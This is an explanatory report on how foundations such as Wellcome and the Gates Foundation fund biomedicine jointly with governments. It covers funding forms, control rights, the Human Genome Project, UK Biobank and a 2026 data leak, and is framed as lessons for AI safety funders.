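# Joint funding of biomedicine by Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and governments, and what it teaches AI safety funders

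## The funders and the forms that joint funding takes

In joint funding of biomedicine, also called co-funding, two or more independent funders pay for one programme under some agreement about its aims. They usually include at least one charitable foundation and at least one government. Since the 1980s, joint funding has paid for some of the largest projects in the life sciences, including the Human Genome Project, which sequenced the human genome, and CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Foundations and governments now also fund research on AI safety, so they face choices that biomedical funders faced decades ago.

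### Two foundations

Wellcome is a London charity founded in 1936 under the will of Henry Wellcome, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust*. Returns on its endowment pay for its work. In January 2026 Wellcome described this investment portfolio, then worth £39.9 billion, as its only source of funds. It spent £1,916 million (about $2.5 billion) in the year to September 2025, the third year of a ten-year plan to spend £16 billion.

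British charities generally record a multi-year grant when they commit to it, so their reported spending rises and falls with the timing of large awards. For 2023/24, Wellcome reported £1.6 billion of charitable spending but paid out £1.1 billion in cash (Wellcome, 2024). Most of the money reaches researchers through competitive grants. Wellcome's *Grant funding data for 2024/25* lists 711 awards worth £1.3 billion, and Wellcome received 4,289 applications that year.

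Bill Gates, its donor, still chairs the Seattle-based Gates Foundation and directs it with a governing board. Mark Suzman is chief executive. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation (2026) announced an annual payout of $9 billion, of which no more than $1.25 billion may go to running costs. About 70% of the budget goes to its two health goals, ending preventable deaths of mothers and children and ending deadly infectious diseases. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the previous year's budget was $8.74 billion.

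In May 2025 Gates announced that the foundation would spend another $200 billion and close at the end of 2045, which is longer notice than most funders give. Suzman expects to hold spending at $9 billion a year for five years whatever the markets do, and to raise it after that, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). Those five years would use $45 billion of the total, so spending would have to average about $10 billion a year over the remaining fifteen. Partners can therefore expect somewhat more Gates money in the 2030s and none after 2045.

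### Research agencies and aid ministries

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a federal agency of 27 institutes and centres. Its budget for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, is $47.493 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). That is about four times the combined annual spending of Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. Roughly four-fifths of the NIH budget pays for work at universities, hospitals and other outside institutions.

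Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) is much smaller. The science ministry, DSIT, planned £602 million for it in 2025/26, less than a third of Wellcome's spending. No comparable figure exists for 2026/27, because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body to which the MRC belongs, has changed how it budgets. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* breaks down funding by council only for curiosity-driven research, where the MRC has £113 million for projects that applicants propose themselves. Programmes shared by several councils fund the MRC's other work. Although the MRC still exists, a charity used to working with a single medical council that had its own budget may in effect be dealing with a different partner.

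India's Department of Biotechnology has ₹3,446 crore (about $400 million) for 2026/27, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Detailed Demands for Grants*. The British and Indian governments also fund health research through other bodies. Still, a foundation that is a junior partner to the NIH can easily be the richer partner in London or Delhi, which gives it a stronger bargaining position there.

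Aid ministries are the remaining kind of public funder. Their health spending goes mostly to buying and delivering vaccines, drugs and care in poorer countries, but sometimes also to developing products those countries need. The money comes from foreign-affairs or aid budgets. In the United States, separate bills fund aid and the NIH, so the government can cut aid without cutting the NIH in the same year.

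### What each kind of funder can promise

Congress funds the NIH one year at a time, and most of the money is available for only one year. For fiscal 2026 the president asked for $27.915 billion, a cut of 40.6%. Congress instead passed a 1.0% increase, which the president signed into law on 3 February 2026, four months after the fiscal year had begun. Until then, a partner could not know whether the agency would have $28 billion or $47 billion. The later years of a grant are also uncertain. UCSF's *NIH Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Update and Policy Guidance* notes that they depend on the availability of appropriations.

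The next budget is also late. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), which covers the Senate's health and foreign-aid bills, appeared on 18 November 2026, seven weeks into the fiscal year those bills are meant to fund. A stopgap law expires on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, describes both the funding amounts and the protective conditions as unsettled.

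An American president can ask Congress to cancel money it has already approved, and Congress then has 45 days to act. If the fiscal year ends first, the money lapses without a vote, which is called a pocket rescission. Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion of foreign aid this way in 2025, and that the Supreme Court upheld its right to do so. In September 2026 the administration cancelled another $810 million the same way, including $28 million for health research. Senior appropriators of both parties called that illegal. For anyone relying on an American aid pledge, the 2025 ruling matters more than the size of either cancellation, because a vote of Congress no longer guarantees payment.

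India's Department of Biotechnology spent less than its original budget in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. The Government of India's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2024-2025* give the department's original budget for 2023/24 as ₹2,683.86 crore and the revised figure as ₹1,607.32 crore. Its gross spending that year was ₹1,537.81 crore, or 57% of the original budget, according to the *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026*. In 2024/25 it spent 88% of its original budget. The government has since revised the 2025/26 budget down from ₹3,446.64 crore to ₹2,830.45 crore.

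Some governments plan further ahead. UKRI has a four-year settlement of £38.6 billion, from 2026/27 to 2029/30, although it treats the individual budget lines as a guide and expects to move money between them.

Government agencies that join a programme also have duties to their legislature. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for the 2027 health bill, directs agencies to consult the committee at least four weeks before they announce any action on a programme for which the committee has given instructions. It also directs them to report, after the year ends, who received competitive grants and by what criteria. A joint programme that includes such an agency has to allow for these duties, even if its other members can move faster.

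Foundations answer to trustees or a board, whom no election can replace, but their budgets are exposed to markets. Wellcome's portfolio lost £1 billion in 2022/23, when its return was the lowest since 2008, according to Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments rebound to £37.6bn after £1bn drop* (2025). Yet its charitable spending only slipped from £1.7 billion that year to £1.6 billion the next, because trustees with a large endowment can draw on past gains in a bad year. Its chair argued in 2019 that Wellcome could take risks that governments or other charities would find harder, because it does not depend on public funds. This is the charity's view of itself, but the budget figures make it plausible, at least for risky work that takes more than a year to produce results.

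The foundations' weakness is that very few people make their decisions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy called the plan to close the Gates Foundation a surprise, and no partner had a vote on it.

### Forms of joint funding

In *parallel funding*, each funder pays its own grantees but coordinates its plans and rules with the other funders. *Matched funding* sets one funder's contribution at a fixed ratio to another's, such as 1:1. In a *pooled fund*, funders pay into one account, and a single body decides how to spend the money. *Earmarking* restricts a funder's contribution to a named purpose, and can occur within a pooled fund.

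An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A foundation has $60 million and a government agency has $40 million, and both want a new treatment for the same parasitic disease.

| Form | Money in the programme | Who sets priorities | Who picks recipients | If the agency leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | $100m in two streams | Each funder for its own stream, after comparing plans | Each funder for its own stream | Its grantees lose $40m; the foundation's grantees keep $60m |
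| Matched 1:1 | $80m | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names | The match falls to zero and the programme stops, unless the foundation waives the rule |
| Pooled | $100m in one account | The fund's board | The fund's board | $60m remains, and the board decides what to cut |
| Pooled, with the agency's share earmarked for children | $100m in one account | The agency for $40m, the board for $60m | The fund's board | $60m remains, with no sum reserved for children |

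Matching makes the programme smaller here, since the foundation may pay only as much as the agency does and keeps its other $20 million. In return, the foundation gains leverage. If the agency cuts its share by $10 million, the programme loses $20 million, which makes the cut harder to defend. This partly addresses *crowding out*, in which one funder's money leads another to spend less than it otherwise would. But matching also makes the programme more fragile, because the foundation's contribution falls whenever the agency has to cut its own.

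Officials sometimes use the word "matching" loosely. UKRI, for example, aims for at least £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money, averaged over its portfolio. This is a target rather than matched funding in the strict sense, because no payment depends on reaching it.

Control of the pooled fund depends on how the board votes. If votes are proportional to contributions, the foundation has 60% of them and wins every disagreement. If each funder has one vote, the agency, which contributes 40% of the money, can block any decision.

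An earmark often has less effect than its size suggests, because it shifts only the amount by which it exceeds what the board would have spent on that purpose anyway. The agency's $40 million restriction would shift $15 million to children if the board had planned to spend $25 million on them, and nothing if it had planned to spend $50 million.

Funders also choose when to pay. *Push funding* pays for research in advance, whatever the result. The two funders might give three laboratories $30 million each, and if all three fail, the funders lose the $90 million. *Pull funding* is a promise to pay only if somebody delivers a specified result. The funders write the specification and pay whoever meets it, so they never pick a recipient. Developers carry the risk of failure and will want compensation for it. A company that expects to spend $20 million for a one-in-four chance of success needs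 a promised payment of more than $80 million to expect a profit, because a quarter of $80 million only covers its spending. It needs more if it discounts the payment for the years of waiting.

Pull funding also works only if developers believe the money will still be available when they finish, perhaps eight or ten years later. A foundation with an endowment can promise this fairly easily, but an agency whose appropriation lapses each September can't unless its government finds a legal way to bind its successors. Donors who wanted an advance market commitment, a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a set specification, had to solve this problem.

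### Five questions and a test

The name of a form only partly describes how an arrangement works. Two programmes with the same 1:1 ratio can put entirely different people in charge, as the matched row of the table shows. The answers to five questions give a more accurate picture.

1. Who pays? Pledges, budgets and cash are different things, and the gap between them can be wide.
2. Who sets priorities? This may be a board or a single dominant donor, or a legislature that wrote its wishes into the appropriation.
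3. Who chooses the recipients? Funders often hand this to expert reviewers even where they keep a tight hold on priorities.
4. Who controls the results? Data, patents, prices and supply all come under this heading, and a company in the partnership will usually want different terms from a charity.
5. What happens when a funder leaves? The answer depends on how much notice it owes, who looks after grants already running, and whether anyone else has agreed to fill the gap.

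The last four questions concern *control rights*, which are the powers to set priorities, choose recipients, decide how results are used, and leave the arrangement. These rights need not be proportional to funding, so a funder may provide most of the money but hold few of them, or provide little and still have a veto.

An arrangement counts as *durable* if it outlasts its first funding term and survives either the loss of a funder or a change of leadership. Renewal alone is weak evidence of durability, because the people who renew a programme are often the ones who started it and have reasons to think well of it. Continuing after one of them leaves is harder. A young fund that has never lost a major contributor or changed its leadership has not yet met this standard, even if its finances are healthy. Durability also differs from success, because a project can reach its goal and close on schedule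 before it could count as durable, and a programme can last for decades without doing what its funders set it up to do.

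## Wellcome, the Sanger Centre and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was a public effort to read the three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA and give the result away. Two American agencies, the NIH and the Department of Energy, started it in 1990 with a planned budget of about $200 million a year for 15 years. Wellcome joined two years later and eventually paid for a third of the sequence. This was mostly parallel funding, and the funders tried to agree on whose laboratories would sequence what. The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that Wellcome's part was a clear case of leverage, in which a charity's money moved a much larger government funder.

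### An offer from Seattle

In 1991 John Sulston and Robert Waterston were sequencing the genome of a small nematode worm, Sulston at the MRC's molecular biology laboratory in Cambridge and Waterston at Washington University in St Louis. Theirs was the most productive sequencing project in the world, but their pilot grants would soon run out, and sequencing the rest of the genome would cost about ten times as much as those grants. The NIH would pay half only if the MRC paid the other half, about £10 million, and neither man felt sure that the MRC would.

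*The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) recounts that Frederick Bourke, an investor, wanted to hire Sulston and Waterston to run a sequencing company in Seattle. They considered it seriously until they learned that Bourke hoped to patent the sequence and had no interest in the worm they studied. By January 1992 they were close to refusing. James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome programme, did not know this and visited the head of the MRC in London to warn that Britain might lose Sulston. The director of Sulston's laboratory then approached Bridget Ogilvie, the new director of Wellcome, which set in motion the British funding. Waterston also used the threat of their leaving to press the NIH for more money.

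Wellcome had money to spend because it was selling shares in the drug company that Henry Wellcome had left it. Within a year, Ogilvie's budget rose from £91 million to £200 million. At first Wellcome and the MRC thought of paying £2 million each, just to keep Sulston. Ogilvie saw that Wellcome could do far more, and its governors soon approved a proposal for £40–50 million. The MRC, unwilling to let a charity take over its project, then found the £10 million for the worm. On this account, Wellcome's arrival drew in public money rather than crowding it out. The MRC ended up paying for the worm genome and Wellcome for the human and yeast work, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data rules.

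The new laboratory, the Sanger Centre, opened in 1993 at Hinxton, near Cambridge. Wellcome had leased the estate and then bought it for two or three million pounds, so that Britain could bid to host a European institute for biological data on the same site. A separate company, Genome Research Limited, managed the laboratory, and the MRC had a seat on its board.

The partnership lasted about two years on these terms. In 1995 Sulston asked the two funders for another £147.2 million over seven years, enough to sequence a third of the human genome by 2002. As Sulston understood it, they would share the cost equally. Wellcome gave about £60 million, enough for a sixth of the genome, and regarded this as its half. The MRC gave £10 million over five years from a special government allocation, and some of that was for the worm. Dai Rees, then head of the MRC, later explained that Wellcome could make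 definite commitments, while the MRC could only express informal intentions until the government had decided.

Wellcome did not cover the missing half, so this informal 1:1 match proved as fragile as a written one. The MRC soon lost its place on the board. Mike Dexter, who later became Wellcome's director, defended the decision to wait on the grounds that machines and reagents were getting cheaper. The cost per base did fall from £0.50 to below £0.10 in five years. Michael Morgan, who ran the genome work for Wellcome, said instead that Wellcome had wanted to take the risk, but that £60 million was already a very large part of its budget. It was also the largest grant Wellcome had ever made.

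### The Bermuda Principles

By 1995 several laboratories were sequencing the same popular regions of the genome, and companies were trying to patent fragments of genes. Sulston, Waterston and Morgan wanted an agreement on who would sequence which regions and when they would release the data. Wellcome sponsored a meeting of about 50 scientists, officials and company researchers in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996.

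An American rule from 1992 let laboratories withhold their data for up to six months to check it and consider patents. Sulston and Waterston proposed that laboratories instead put every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases online automatically, preferably each day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. They already released their worm data this way, which helped laboratories find errors and avoid repeating one another's work.

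Many delegates worried about quality. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, boycotted the meeting and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to know whether its machines were running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a non-profit sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* against imposing the rule on every laboratory. Supporters replied that the daily data would carry a clear warning and that a checked version would follow. This addressed the worry about misleading users, but laboratories were still uncomfortable about exposing their mistakes every night. One American laboratory head later called that exposure "punishment by public humiliation". It also helped keep the project on schedule.

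The other dispute concerned patents. Daily release was meant partly to keep raw sequence out of private hands, because a sequence that is already public is hard to patent. This conflicted with American law. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other grantees the first right to patent what they invent with federal money, so the NIH could not simply forbid patents. In April 1996 it made rapid release a condition of its human sequencing grants, stated that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting, and promised to monitor what grantees did. Wellcome faced no such law and bound its own grantees to the Principles the same year.

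Delegates endorsed the Principles by a show of hands, voting as individuals, and many had no authority to commit their funders. Official accounts describe the vote as unanimous, but Olson doubted that there was even a majority. Money mattered more than the vote, since the NIH and Wellcome together funded 90% of the project's human sequencing, as Maxson Jones and colleagues report. Germany, France and Japan each had policies, in force or in preparation, that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. Morgan recalled that the large centres would "roll over" any group that refused, by sequencing its share themselves. In Germany, the sequencing leader André Rosenthal fought his own government to get daily release accepted.

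Wellcome's *The Human Genome Project*, a recent account for the public, describes a requirement to release data within 24 hours. In 1997, however, some centres were still releasing data only every three months, for technical reasons. The two main funders had changed the norm for data release, even though they could not get every centre to comply.

### May 1998

By early 1998 Sulston and Morgan had prepared a new bid to raise Sanger's share of the genome from a sixth to a third, restoring the half that nobody had funded in 1995. Sulston writes that they also wanted to match large American commitments expected later that year. Wellcome's governors were due to consider the bid on Wednesday 13 May, but a competitor appeared in the days before the meeting.

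- Friday 8 May: Venter met the heads of the NIH and of its genome institute. A new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. Its backer was Perkin-Elmer, which owned the maker of the sequencing machines that almost every genome laboratory used.
- Sunday 10 May: *The New York Times* reported the plan and suggested that Congress might ask why it should keep paying for the public project.
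- Monday 11 May: at a press conference in Washington, with the leaders of the public project beside him, Venter proposed that they leave the human genome to the company and sequence the mouse instead.
- Wednesday 13 May: Wellcome's governors heard Sulston speak for a few minutes and approved the bid.
- Friday 15 May: Morgan and Sulston announced the decision at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, where the project's scientists were meeting. The audience stood and cheered.

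The Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* gives the terms. Wellcome would add £110 million over seven years, bringing its total to £205 million. It was reviewing patents based solely on DNA sequence and was prepared to challenge them. It also offered to discuss an international agreement under which Britain might sequence up to half the genome. Such an agreement would have let the public project survive a large American withdrawal, but Sanger's share stayed at a third.

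BioWorld, a trade publication, called Wellcome's move a direct challenge to Venter's company, Celera. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* describes the timing as a coincidence. Both are partly right, since the bid was already months old but Wellcome's threat over patents was a response to Celera. Morgan had at first feared that Venter's plan would sink the bid, because the governors might see no reason to pay for work a company was going to do anyway. The argument changed because of how Celera planned to control the data. It intended to release its sequence every three months rather than daily, and to patent between 100 and 300 genes. If it had promised immediate release and no patents, Morgan's fear would have been much better founded.

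### Washington's response

Late in May the project's leaders met in Virginia to plan the next five years. Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, told them that American centres could expect much more money if they agreed on a strategy. On 17 June a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether Celera made the federal project redundant. Venter said that the public project should adapt to new initiatives and move on to disease research sooner. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome institute, replied that the project had met every target on time and within budget. Olson predicted that Venter's method would leave 100,000 serious gaps. The subcommittee heard no apparent reason to stop funding the public project. In September Collins announced a faster plan to produce a rough draft of the genome by 2001 and the finished sequence by 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

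The public funders then nearly fell out over how to divide the sequencing. Sanger and most other centres had each claimed particular chromosomes, which they mapped before sequencing. In October Eric Lander, whose centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts was short of mapped DNA, proposed that any laboratory with spare capacity should sequence pieces picked at random from the whole genome. This would be fast, but American laboratories would be sequencing parts of chromosomes that Sanger had claimed, and the smaller European and Japanese groups might have nothing left to do.

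Collins moved towards a version of Lander's plan. Morgan, whom the Americans had left out of the correspondence, objected that the NIH and Wellcome had agreed to manage their own centres. That agreement did little to resolve the dispute, because a change of method in one country would disrupt the work in the other, and no joint body had the authority to decide. In an email headed "Friendly fire", Sulston accused Collins of endangering the international project and warned that Sanger might have to proceed alone.

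The threat got Sanger a hearing. Varmus met Sulston in London in November, and the heads of the five largest sequencing centres met in Washington in December. Sanger kept its chromosomes, and the American agencies promised to ensure that the rest were finished. Waterston and Sulston offered to supply other laboratories with mapped DNA, and Lander could choose pieces at random if the supply ran short. In practice, Waterston's laboratory supplied nearly all of the mapped DNA. Sanger's mappers gave Lander very little, which Sulston admits was embarrassing.

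The five centres, four American and one British, became known as the G5 and effectively ran the project from then on. In February 1999 Collins proposed finishing the draft in little more than a year. Waterston had doubts, but Sulston's support turned the discussion in the plan's favour. The funders announced the new date in March. Wellcome would release £48 million to Sanger over the next 12 months, according to the Sanger Institute's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999). The NIH gave $81.6 million, or about £50 million, to three American centres for ten months, and the Department of Energy put $40 million into its own centre.

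Five smaller American centres learned that they would receive nothing in this round. The announcement also surprised the German, French and Japanese groups, which had accepted the Bermuda rules and regarded themselves as partners. Rosenthal told *Science* that the announcement gave the impression his group was not needed. Sulston recounts that at a meeting in May the foreign groups won recognition of their claims to parts of the genome, but only as long as they kept up with the new timetable. On 26 June 2000 the public project and Celera jointly announced their drafts, with Bill Clinton in Washington and Tony Blair in London.

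### How much of this was leverage?

People at the centre of the project thought Wellcome's decision in May 1998 had influenced the NIH. In Sulston's book, Collins calls it "a shot in the arm", Watson says it was psychologically critical, and Waterston says it helped a timid NIH stand up straighter. All three were on the same side as Sulston, and they describe a change in mood rather than budget.

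The case for a financial effect is weaker. At the exchange rate of the 1999 announcement, £110 million was about $176 million over seven years, less than the Americans had originally planned to spend in a single year. Wellcome's bid was partly a response to an expected American increase. The NIH had also planned to review its pilot projects in 1998 and then choose a strategy for the final phase, so some expansion would probably have come without Wellcome. Wellcome's decision more plausibly helped by making the public project harder to abandon during the weeks when the project's leaders feared that Congress would abandon it.

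Wellcome's independence from government allowed it to decide quickly, but did not guarantee that it would. It made its decision five days after Venter met the NIH, while the NIH took four months to publish a plan and ten to announce the large grants. It could act within days only because Sanger's staff had spent months on the bid and Wellcome's governors already had a meeting scheduled. In 1995, when there was no rival, Wellcome had taken most of a year over a similar request and funded half of it.

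Celera probably did more than Wellcome to change the pace. In 1994 Waterston had proposed producing a rough draft first and finishing it later. The NIH was cautious and gave him a quarter of what he asked for in the first year, but it adopted a draft-first plan within months of Celera's appearance. Costs had fallen by then, which made the idea easier to accept, so the two periods are not perfectly comparable. But falling costs alone do not explain why the NIH moved so suddenly. Wellcome might well have approved Sanger's bid even without Celera, since the expert reports on it were favourable.

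Influence over strategy came mainly from Sanger's share of the output. By May 1998 Sanger had produced a third of all the human sequence, and the Americans could not easily meet their deadline without it. Germany, France and Japan had government backing and had accepted the same data rules, but their laboratories produced little sequence, and none of them joined the G5. The MRC, which had helped to start the field in Britain, also lost its say once it stopped paying a large share of the costs.

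Wellcome's ownership of the site made that share possible. Wellcome could build at Hinxton with room to expand, and keep hundreds of trained staff working to a single plan. Sanger could also threaten to continue alone more credibly than a set of university laboratories on separate grants could have. If Wellcome had spent the same £205 million on grants to American universities, it might have bought as much sequence, but it would probably have had less say in how the project ran. But ownership alone was not enough. Wellcome already owned the site in 1995, when it could not get the MRC to pay half and the NIH turned down the faster plan.

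### Drug companies as partners

Some large drug companies also wanted basic genetic data to be free, because they feared having to buy it from smaller firms that held the patents. From 1995 Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments of human genes and publish them within 48 hours. In 1999 Wellcome and ten drug companies began jointly funding the SNP Consortium, a non-profit that looked for places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. The consortium, too, released its results to everyone.

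This alliance was easier than the one between Wellcome and the NIH. The companies competed to sell drugs, not genome maps, so they lost little by sharing the map with rivals. An open-release rule is harder to agree on when a partner hopes to sell the data itself, as Celera did.

### Sanger in 2026

The public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original target. Wellcome now says it contributed £210 million in total, close to the £205 million it had promised in 1998. The Sanger Centre, now called the Wellcome Sanger Institute, later did sequencing for UK Biobank, a large British health study.

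The Sanger Institute's *Funding* describes the institute as a wholly owned charitable subsidiary of Wellcome, which provides its core funding. Genome Research Limited's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* puts those core grants at £132.5 million in the year to September 2025, or 80% of its grants, and its total income at £180.3 million. The institute counts as durable because it has outlasted its first grants, the MRC's withdrawal as a joint funder and Sulston's retirement, but the equal partnership that Sulston expected at the start was not durable. Britain's research councils still support some of the institute's work as outside grant-makers. Grants from funders other than Wellcome came to £30.6 million, about a sixth of the institute's income, so it could not continue at anything like its present size without Wellcome.

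## UK Biobank and its public, charitable and company funders

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health records, genetic data and biological samples from half a million volunteers, and makes them available to approved researchers worldwide. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, aged 40 to 69, and the charity has followed their health since. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 records more than 22,000 researchers using the data and more than 18,000 published papers. Wellcome owns the Sanger Institute outright, but at UK Biobank it has the same formal powers as a public funder that has paid more than twice as much. In April 2026 participants' data appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site, which raised doubts about how closely either funder had been monitoring the charity.

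### Why the funders created a separate charity

The MRC and Wellcome began planning UK Biobank in 1998 and committed money to it in 2002, together with the Department of Health and the Scottish Executive. *A contemporary history of the origins and development of UK Biobank* (Langan 2007) draws on 76 interviews and the MRC's files to explain why the funders did not give a university a grant. One funder's representative said that the biobank would have belonged more to the university than to the country's researchers. Volunteers might also have hesitated to give their DNA to a government database or a profit-making company. The funders chose to set up a charitable company, which also allowed them to act together. In 2003 a health minister told Parliament that the MRC and Wellcome would each pay up to £28 million and the Department of Health £5 million (Hansard 2003).

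The scientists who joined the study found this structure hard to work with. A central company in Manchester would control the money and the data, while six regional groups of universities recruited the volunteers. Members of the committee that drafted the scientific plan complained that the funders had fixed the number of participants before the committee first met. The regional groups objected that they would get no early access to data they had helped to collect. Funders' representatives replied that the idea had come from scientists, and that the funders had stepped back once the company existed. Langan found that people on all sides were confused about who was in control.

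UK Biobank's first chief executive resigned in late 2004. Rory Collins, an Oxford epidemiologist, took over in 2005 as both chief executive and principal investigator. People on all sides thought this settled who was in charge, and Collins still held both posts twenty years later. UK Biobank counts as durable because it has outlasted its first funding term and a change of leadership.

### What the two founders control

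UK Biobank Limited has two members, Wellcome and UKRI, the MRC's parent body. Under the articles, each member may appoint one director, and the board appoints the others with the members' agreement. The Charity Commission's *Trustees UK BIOBANK LIMITED* lists ten trustees, so the members can fill two seats themselves and must agree to the appointments for the other eight. The two directors appointed by the members have equal votes, and the chair is independent.

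UK Biobank's *Our Board* describes the trustees as accountable to the two members. A funder's representative told Langan that the members also had to agree to "all sorts of major decisions". The members can change the company's articles, and did so in 2007 and 2015, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document UK BIOBANK LIMITED*. Company law requires a three-quarters majority to change the articles, so if each member has one vote, neither can do it alone.

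These powers are limited because a director Wellcome appoints is a trustee of UK Biobank and has to act in its interests, even when Wellcome would prefer something else.

### Equal payments, then unequal ones

A table of awards from UK Biobank (2024), which runs to July of that year, shows how the founders' contributions diverged.

| Purpose | MRC | Wellcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and recruitment, 2004–2010 | £26.8m | £26.8m |
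| Running costs, 2010–2029 | £53.4m | £53.2m |
| Body and brain scans | £41.6m | £24.6m |
| Genetics and the data platform | £43.0m | £20.0m |
| New building and sample store | £129.1m | – |
| Other | £9.3m | £7.4m |
| Total | £303.2m | £132.0m |

The founders have split the cost of recruiting the volunteers and running the charity almost equally for 25 years. Three-quarters of the £171.2 million gap between their total contributions comes from the £127.6 million that the science ministry approved in December 2023 for the new building and sample store in Manchester.

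The table leaves out most of the money for UK Biobank's largest genetics project, the £200 million sequencing of all its participants. The only entry for it is £3.0 million from the MRC. Counting the £50 million that UKRI and Wellcome each contributed, public funders have paid about 1.9 times as much as Wellcome, rather than 2.3 times.

Wellcome has nevertheless kept its equal powers, because under the articles they depend on membership rather than funding. The MRC had no such protection at the Sanger Centre, where it lost its place on the board after declining to pay half.

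Neither founder has left UK Biobank, so nobody knows how well it would cope if one did. Its £52.0 million of core funding has to last until June 2029, and £31.6 million of that remained in September 2025. Funding after June 2029 depends on a five-yearly review. Researchers paid £12.5 million in fees in the latest year, but the charity's free reserves of £7.9 million would cover only about four months of core running costs.

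### The £200 million sequencing deal

In September 2019 the government announced a project to sequence the whole genomes of UK Biobank's participants. The MRC had already paid for a pilot on the first 50,000, which left about 450,000. The government's *World's largest genetics project to tackle deadly diseases launches* (2019) lists £50 million from UKRI, £50 million from Wellcome, and £100 million from Amgen, AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and Johnson & Johnson. In return, the four companies had exclusive access to the new data for nine months, which the announcement did not mention. Nine months is now UK Biobank's standard term for any academic or commercial project that generates new data from the samples and asks for exclusive access.

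The companies' £100 million brought the sequencing forward and gave them nine months to look for drug targets before any rival outside the group could. It did not give them ownership of the sequences, which they had to return to UK Biobank. If somebody else had paid for the sequencing, they could have used the data on the same terms as everyone else. Nine months is short compared with the decade or more it usually takes to develop a drug, but it could decide who files a patent first. All four companies also joined a larger group that paid to measure about 3,000 proteins in 62,000 participants, so they evidently thought this kind of data was worth paying for.

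The sequencing cost about £440 per genome, of which taxpayers and Wellcome paid half. Other researchers got the first 200,000 genomes in November 2021 and had access to the rest by November 2024. In exchange, they had to wait and may have lost some patents to the companies. UK Biobank counts more than 750 patents that draw on its data, but that includes patents from all academic and commercial users, so it is weak evidence of the value of a head start.

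Wellcome had accepted a long delay, given that it once helped to write the Bermuda rule of daily data release. The drug companies in the SNP Consortium had done without exclusive access, but the consortium's map was not linked to medical records. Researchers can link UK Biobank's genomes to the illnesses of half a million people, so the genomes are much more useful for finding drugs and companies have more reason to want them first.

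The deal looks good for the public if the companies would otherwise have stayed out. The case is weaker if they would have paid anyway, or if falling sequencing costs would soon have let the public funders do the work alone. The companies got more generous terms than the regional university groups had received, because the companies were paying for data that did not yet exist, while the universities wanted early use of data that the funders were paying them to collect.

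Two of the funders also had an interest in the organisations doing the sequencing. Wellcome's Sanger Institute was to sequence half of the samples, and Amgen's Icelandic subsidiary, deCODE, was to sequence the other half.

### Matched gifts and the protein study

UK Biobank's founders and the Department of Health paid for most of its early work. From 2022 the charity looked for more private money, and the government encouraged this by offering up to £25 million to match donations. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, gave £8.0 million each, and the government added £16.0 million.

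Because the donors gave first, the size of their gifts determined how much of the public money UK Biobank received, up to the limit. By July 2024 the charity had yet to claim £9 million of the offer. The donors gained little control over how the charity spent the money, because it can use the gifts for its own priorities. It is harder to tell whether the match raised total giving, since either man might have donated without it.

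In January 2025 UK Biobank announced a much larger protein study, with money from 14 drug companies and matching money from the government. It will measure up to 5,400 proteins in blood from all half a million participants, and again in 100,000 samples taken up to 15 years later. Regeneron, an American drug company, is analysing the samples for the group. UK Biobank expected to finish sending them in August 2026 and to start releasing data to other researchers in 2027. Members of the group are also testing a policy that would let outside organisations hold UK Biobank data in their own secure computer systems, if their controls match the charity's.

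### Participants' data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's Oversight Committee investigated, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report on 4 June. Staff had reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or results that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One of the three advertised tables covering all 500,000 people, including diagnosis codes. The records contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers.

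All three listings led back to Chinese hospitals with approved projects. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank banned the institutions, and Alibaba removed the listings with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. It can't be certain, because the committee relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, and a UK Biobank contractor obtained one set of participants' records in connection with a listing.

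For years, researchers had downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. In 2024 the charity made an online platform the default, so that most researchers would analyse the data there. The export was still possible because researchers could download their results, and no system checked whether these files contained participants' records.

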